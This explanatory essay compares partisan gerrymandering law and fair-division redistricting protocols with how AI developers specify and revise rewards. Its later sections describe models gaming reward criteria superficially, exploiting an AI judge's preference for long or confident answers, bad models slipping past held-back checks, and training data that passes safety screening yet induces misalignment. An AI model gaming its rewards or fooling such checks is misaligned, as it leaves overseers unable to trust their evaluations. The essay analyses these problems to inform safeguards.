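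Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, answered that courts can compare a map with what the state's own criteria would have produced without the partisan aim, so they don't need a theory of the fair map. This standard would treat Massachusetts and Maryland differently, whereas a proportional standard would treat them alike because Republicans get about 35% of the vote in both. Republicans in Massachusetts are spread so evenly that ordinary maps give them no seats, while those in Maryland are concentrated in two areas and previously won a seat in each. As for how much partisan advantage is too much, Kagan argued that courts could at least reject a map like North Carolina's, since all 3,000 plans generated by one expert would have elected at least one more Democrat.

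Roberts replied that the gerrymanderers write the criteria, so the same map could be lawful or unlawful depending on what they said they were trying to do. This is a real weakness of the test, because a legislature that expects it can choose criteria that tilt the comparison, much as Utah's tried to do with its symmetry tests. But the objection does little to defend a map that is more extreme than 3,000 others drawn under its drafters' own rules.

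Kagan conceded that the drafters had spoken freely because they thought no court could act against them, and she expected such "smoking guns" to all but disappear if courts began to act. Challengers would then have to infer purpose from effects that nothing else could explain, and only the most extreme maps would have such effects. Fewer maps would therefore fail an intent test than these two cases suggest, although the test might also deter some drafters from attempting such maps.

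The ruling instead gave drafters an incentive to say that their motive was partisan, because federal courts still hear claims of racial gerrymandering. According to The American Prospect (2026), Justice Samuel Alito said partisan advantage was the impetus for the new maps in Texas and California, which the two governors had already admitted. The Court allowed both maps, and the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky argued that those decisions made it urgent to reconsider the 2019 ruling.

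### Different answers from state courts

The 2019 ruling does not bind state courts that apply their own constitutions. The State Democracy Research Initiative counts ten state supreme courts that have ruled judges can hear partisan gerrymandering claims under state law, and four that have ruled they cannot. A court that hears such a claim may still leave the map in place, as the high courts of New Mexico and Kentucky did, according to the Brennan Center's *Status of Partisan Gerrymandering Litigation in State Courts*.

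Differences in constitutional wording explain only part of the disagreement. Florida's constitution bans plans drawn "with the intent to favor or disfavor a political party", and its supreme court used that ban to strike down a congressional map in 2015. Pennsylvania's court did the same in 2018 with a clause that says only that elections must be free and equal. South Carolina's court rejected an argument that its constitution protects equal voting rights more explicitly than the federal one does, according to State Court Report's *League of Women Voters of South Carolina v. Alexander*. New Hampshire's court ruled 3–2 that its constitution gives lawmakers broad control of redistricting, according to NHPR's *In split ruling, NH Supreme Court says it can't review partisan gerrymandering* (2023).

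Samuel Wang, director of the Princeton Gerrymandering Project, said in the Kiowa County Press article *As Supreme Court pulls back on gerrymandering, state courts may decide fate* that basically every state constitution contains something judges could use to limit gerrymanders. Whether they use it can depend on who the judges are. North Carolina's supreme court struck down partisan maps in 2022, then overruled itself in 2023 after an election changed its majority.

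An explicit ban on partisan intent doesn't by itself decide which maps get used. Florida's supreme court let the state use a new Republican-drawn map in the 2026 midterms, according to the Associated Press' *Florida court allows use of new US House districts drawn by Republicans* (2026). The ruling isn't necessarily a finding that the map satisfies the ban, but people still vote under it in that election.

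### Fixed rules and open standards

Roberts and Kagan disagree partly about whether law should use fixed rules or open standards. A fixed rule gives the same answer whoever applies it. Legislators can check a plan for equal population before they pass it, and a judge can't easily manipulate the arithmetic to help a party. The majority wanted any test of partisanship to be similarly "clear, manageable, and politically neutral", a phrase it took from Justice Anthony Kennedy. But drafters can also learn from a precise test how far they can go, as they could from Ohio's cutoffs.

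An open standard, such as a ban on maps that "unduly" favour a party, is harder to game. Drafters don't know exactly what a judge will object to, so they have a reason to stay well inside the limit. But an open standard also gives judges more discretion. They can reach different conclusions about the same map, and voters may suspect judges of helping their own party.

Kagan pointed out that courts already decide whether a business practice does "substantial" harm to competition. Roberts answered that in competition law, judges began with a large body of earlier decisions. Judges could build up a similar body of decisions about maps, but each decision would also show drafters what courts allow, and over time the standard may start to work like a rule.

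A reasonable compromise is to use a fixed rule where the measurement closely matches the aim, as with equal population, and an open standard for what the rules miss. Pennsylvania's court did this in 2018 when it treated the neutral criteria as minimum requirements. A drafter can still learn how the court tends to rule, but meeting the listed criteria no longer guarantees that a map will be upheld.

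A standard also needs a remedy. Ohio's constitution bans congressional plans that unduly favour a party, and the state's supreme court rejected one on 14 January 2022. According to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Neiman v. LaRose* (2022), the legislature then missed its 30-day deadline, a commission adopted a second plan on 2 March, and the state held its primary under that plan on 3 May. The court struck down the second plan on 19 July, too late to order a new map for any election before 2024, as Court News Ohio's *Court Invalidates Second Congressional Map* reports. Ohio used that plan again in 2024. The court could reject plans, but the constitution left the redrawing to politicians who gained from delay. Pennsylvania's court adopted its own replacement within a month.

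### Independent commissions

Another approach is to choose drafters who have less to gain. Ohio moved the job to a commission, but this changed little because the commission consists of elected officials and had a Republican majority. Michigan's voters created a commission of 13 citizens in 2018, with four Democrats, four Republicans and five members who belong to neither party. A plan there normally needs votes from at least two members of each group.

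Under the congressional map that Michigan's commission drew, Democrats won seven of the 13 seats in 2022, when their candidate for governor won by more than ten points. Republicans won seven in 2024, when Donald Trump narrowly carried the state. Ratliff and colleagues' searches had found Michigan plans with as many as ten Democratic or 12 Republican districts, so this map is far from either extreme. But it is only one map, and simple comparisons between states with and without commissions are unreliable because the states may differ in other ways that affect their maps.

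Independent commissions can still make other mistakes. In December 2023, a federal court ruled that Michigan's commission had relied too heavily on race in drawing 13 state legislative districts in the Detroit area. Making a commission independent also doesn't remove the partisan tilt that comes from where people live.

Commissions can be hard to create and easy to undo. Kagan noted that fewer than half the states let citizens put a proposal directly to a vote, and elsewhere reform depends on the legislators who benefit from the existing system. In 2018, Missouri's voters chose to have a nonpartisan demographer draw state legislative districts, but in 2020, before the demographer had drawn a map, they approved the legislature's proposal to abolish the post. California's voters set aside their commission's congressional map in 2025 in response to Texas's redistricting. When a state gives up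 partisan maps on its own, its majority party forgoes seats in Congress while the other party can still use partisan maps to gain seats elsewhere.

### "I cut, you freeze"

A commission needs members whom both parties trust. *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes* (Pegden, Procaccia and Yu, 2017) proposes a procedure that needs only the two parties, similar to sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose.

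The first party draws a complete map. The second party freezes one district, so that nobody can change it, then redraws the others and hands the map back. The first party freezes one of the new districts, redraws the rest, and so on until every district is frozen. One party draws each district and the other chooses to keep it, except for the last district, which is whatever remains.

Suppose party A has 58% of the voters in a state with five districts, and the parties can group voters however they like. If A drew the map alone, it could make every district 58% A and win all five. If B drew it alone, B could win four districts with 52.5% of the voters in each. The table shows one way the game can go when both play as well as possible and A draws first.

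| Drawn by | A's share in each open district (%) | District the other party freezes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58, 58, 58, 58, 58 | 58 | A |
| B | 44, 44, 44, 100 | 100 | A |
| A | 66, 66, 0 | 0 | B |
| B | 32, 100 | 100 | A |
| – | 32 | The last district | B |

A wins three seats, and it also wins three if B draws first. Pegden and colleagues prove that, apart from rounding, the party with most of the votes always wins most of the seats. As the number of districts grows, a party with a share α of the votes wins this share of the seats:

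2α² if α is at most ½, and 1 − 2(1 − α)² if α is more than ½

A party with 55% of the votes wins 59.5% of the seats, and one with 40% wins 32%. Near an even split, the leading party's advantage in seats is about twice its advantage in votes. An efficiency gap of zero requires the same ratio, but here it arises without being written into the rules.

The procedure shares the seats sensibly in this model, but it puts most voters in uncompetitive districts. Two of the final districts in the example are entirely A, one is entirely B, and only the 58% district is even fairly close. Each party packs the other's voters whenever it is behind in the remaining part of the state.

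Pegden and colleagues also consider a party that wants to pack a particular community into one district. If there are n districts and the community is the same size as a district, the other party can ensure that no district contains more than 2/√n of the community. That limit is a third when there are 36 districts, but it rules nothing out when there are four or fewer. The result holds even when districts must be connected. In a simpler procedure, where each party freezes a district that it drew itself, seats are close to proportional, but a party can pack any such community on its first turn.

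The guarantee depends on the other party choosing to protect the community, and that party may lose seats by doing so. Racial minorities, independents and smaller parties have no turn of their own. The model also assumes the two major parties are strict opponents, but they may share an interest in safe seats for their sitting members.

The theorem about seats ignores geography. If A led in every neighbourhood, it would win every district under any map. Pegden and colleagues accept this but think real states rarely look that way. They also acknowledge that a party would want more than a 50.1% majority before counting a district as won, and that compactness and county rules would limit both parties' moves.

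### Define and combine

Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca (2024) propose a shorter procedure in *A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering*. For N districts, one party divides the state into 2N connected pieces of equal population. The other party then joins neighbouring pieces in pairs to make the districts.

Suppose parties A and B have equal support in a state with four districts. If A drew the districts alone, it could give itself 60% support in three and 20% in the fourth, winning three seats. Under the new procedure, A might define six pieces where it has 60% support and two where it has 20%. B can then join each 20% piece to a 60% piece, which makes two districts where A has 40%, and each party wins two seats. A would try to lay out the pieces so that B couldn't pair them this way, so the result depends on the map.

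The pairing stage can't correct everything. If A had 52% support, spread evenly enough to make all eight pieces 52% A, every pairing would give it all four seats. The case for the procedure therefore depends more on real geography than on a general theorem. Palmer and colleagues simulated it with real geographic and election data and found that it greatly reduced the advantage of controlling redistricting. The procedure takes only two moves, so it is easier to run than a game with a round for every district, but it leaves out the same people.

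### Updating a reward as the system changes

People who write criteria can also keep the same optimizer and revise the criteria. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved their results about omitted attributes for a fixed reward. They then modeled a person who inspects the system at regular intervals and can keep the reward, replace it or switch the system off.

This does not help in the worst case. Before the first inspection, the system might destroy much of something people value for a tiny increase in reward, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the system is efficient, meaning it reduces an unrewarded attribute only when doing so frees resources for a rewarded one.

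The designer then needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much people gain from a little more of it relative to the resources it uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

If the designer can reward only J attributes, the best choice is the J with the highest current sensitivity. Near the current state, any efficient change that raises this reward also raises utility. The designer can choose again at each inspection and keep raising utility, as long as the system never moves too far between inspections.

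In the recommendation example, each attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the starting point (1, 1, 7, 7), it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to reward the first two. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. If the system overshoots to (7, 7, 1, 1), they should reward diversity and well-being instead. But if the system moved from the first point to the last between two inspections, the designers would find utility at 16 both times and might not notice that it had reached 20 in between.

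Repeated updates can also stall below the best outcome, as at (3, 3, 3, 8.5), where utility is about 17.5. The first three attributes have the same sensitivity, so a designer who can reward only two has no clear pair to choose, and the guarantee no longer applies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this by rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes together while holding the others fixed. Trading the 8.5 against one of the 3s brings both to 6.4 and raises utility to about 18.8, and further trades raise it to 20.

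This method requires designers to know how much people would value a little more of each attribute, including those that are hard to measure. It also assumes that the system doesn't interfere with the updates. Ohio's redistricting didn't meet comparable conditions, because the drafters influenced when a new plan would appear and elections arrived faster than the court could respond.

### Writing new rubric criteria during training

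Rezaei and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. A fixed rubric reflects the kind of answers its writer expected before training. Their method compares answers from the model in training with those from a reference model, uses the differences to find criteria that the rubric lacks, and adds them to the reward while training continues. For example, if the model has started to pad its answers, the comparison can produce a criterion against padding.

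The new method improved results over training with fixed rubrics, on tests that included general instructions, hard science questions and experts' own rubrics. The largest gain was 8%, and typical gains were smaller. These results support revising rubrics during training. The added criteria often concerned transparency, practicality, organisation and reasoning.

Comparing answers reveals only the faults they don't share. If both models make the same false claim, the comparison won't lead to a new criterion, and the model that writes the criteria may share the mistake. The policy can also learn to satisfy each added criterion superficially. Ohio's court had the same problem with its cutoff, although a developer can make the next change much faster than a court can.

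### Overall judgments and held-back criteria

An AI judge that gives one overall score is somewhat like a court applying an open standard. A policy can't earn points item by item, and the judge can penalize a fault that nobody listed. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on an overall score did better than training on a weighted sum. But overall judges also have the discretion that critics of open standards worry about. If a judge consistently gives higher scores to confident or long answers, training can exploit that tendency even though it appears in no rubric.

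Developers can also keep some criteria out of the reward and use them only to check the result, as with the doctors' separate criteria in that experiment. Those criteria would start to become less independent if developers used them to choose between models, even without adding them to the reward.

Suppose a held-back check wrongly passes a bad model 10% of the time. If a developer tests 20 bad models, whose chances of passing are independent, and keeps any that pass, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through. The check's error rate on each model is still 10%, but the developer is now likely to keep a bad one. Training directly on the check can get a bad model through much faster, because it makes the features that fool the check more common.

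The same problem affects checks on training data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Developers can keep a held-back check useful for longer by using it rarely, revealing only whether a model passed, and replacing its criteria between training runs. Each replacement takes expert time, and new criteria written by the same people may miss the same faults.
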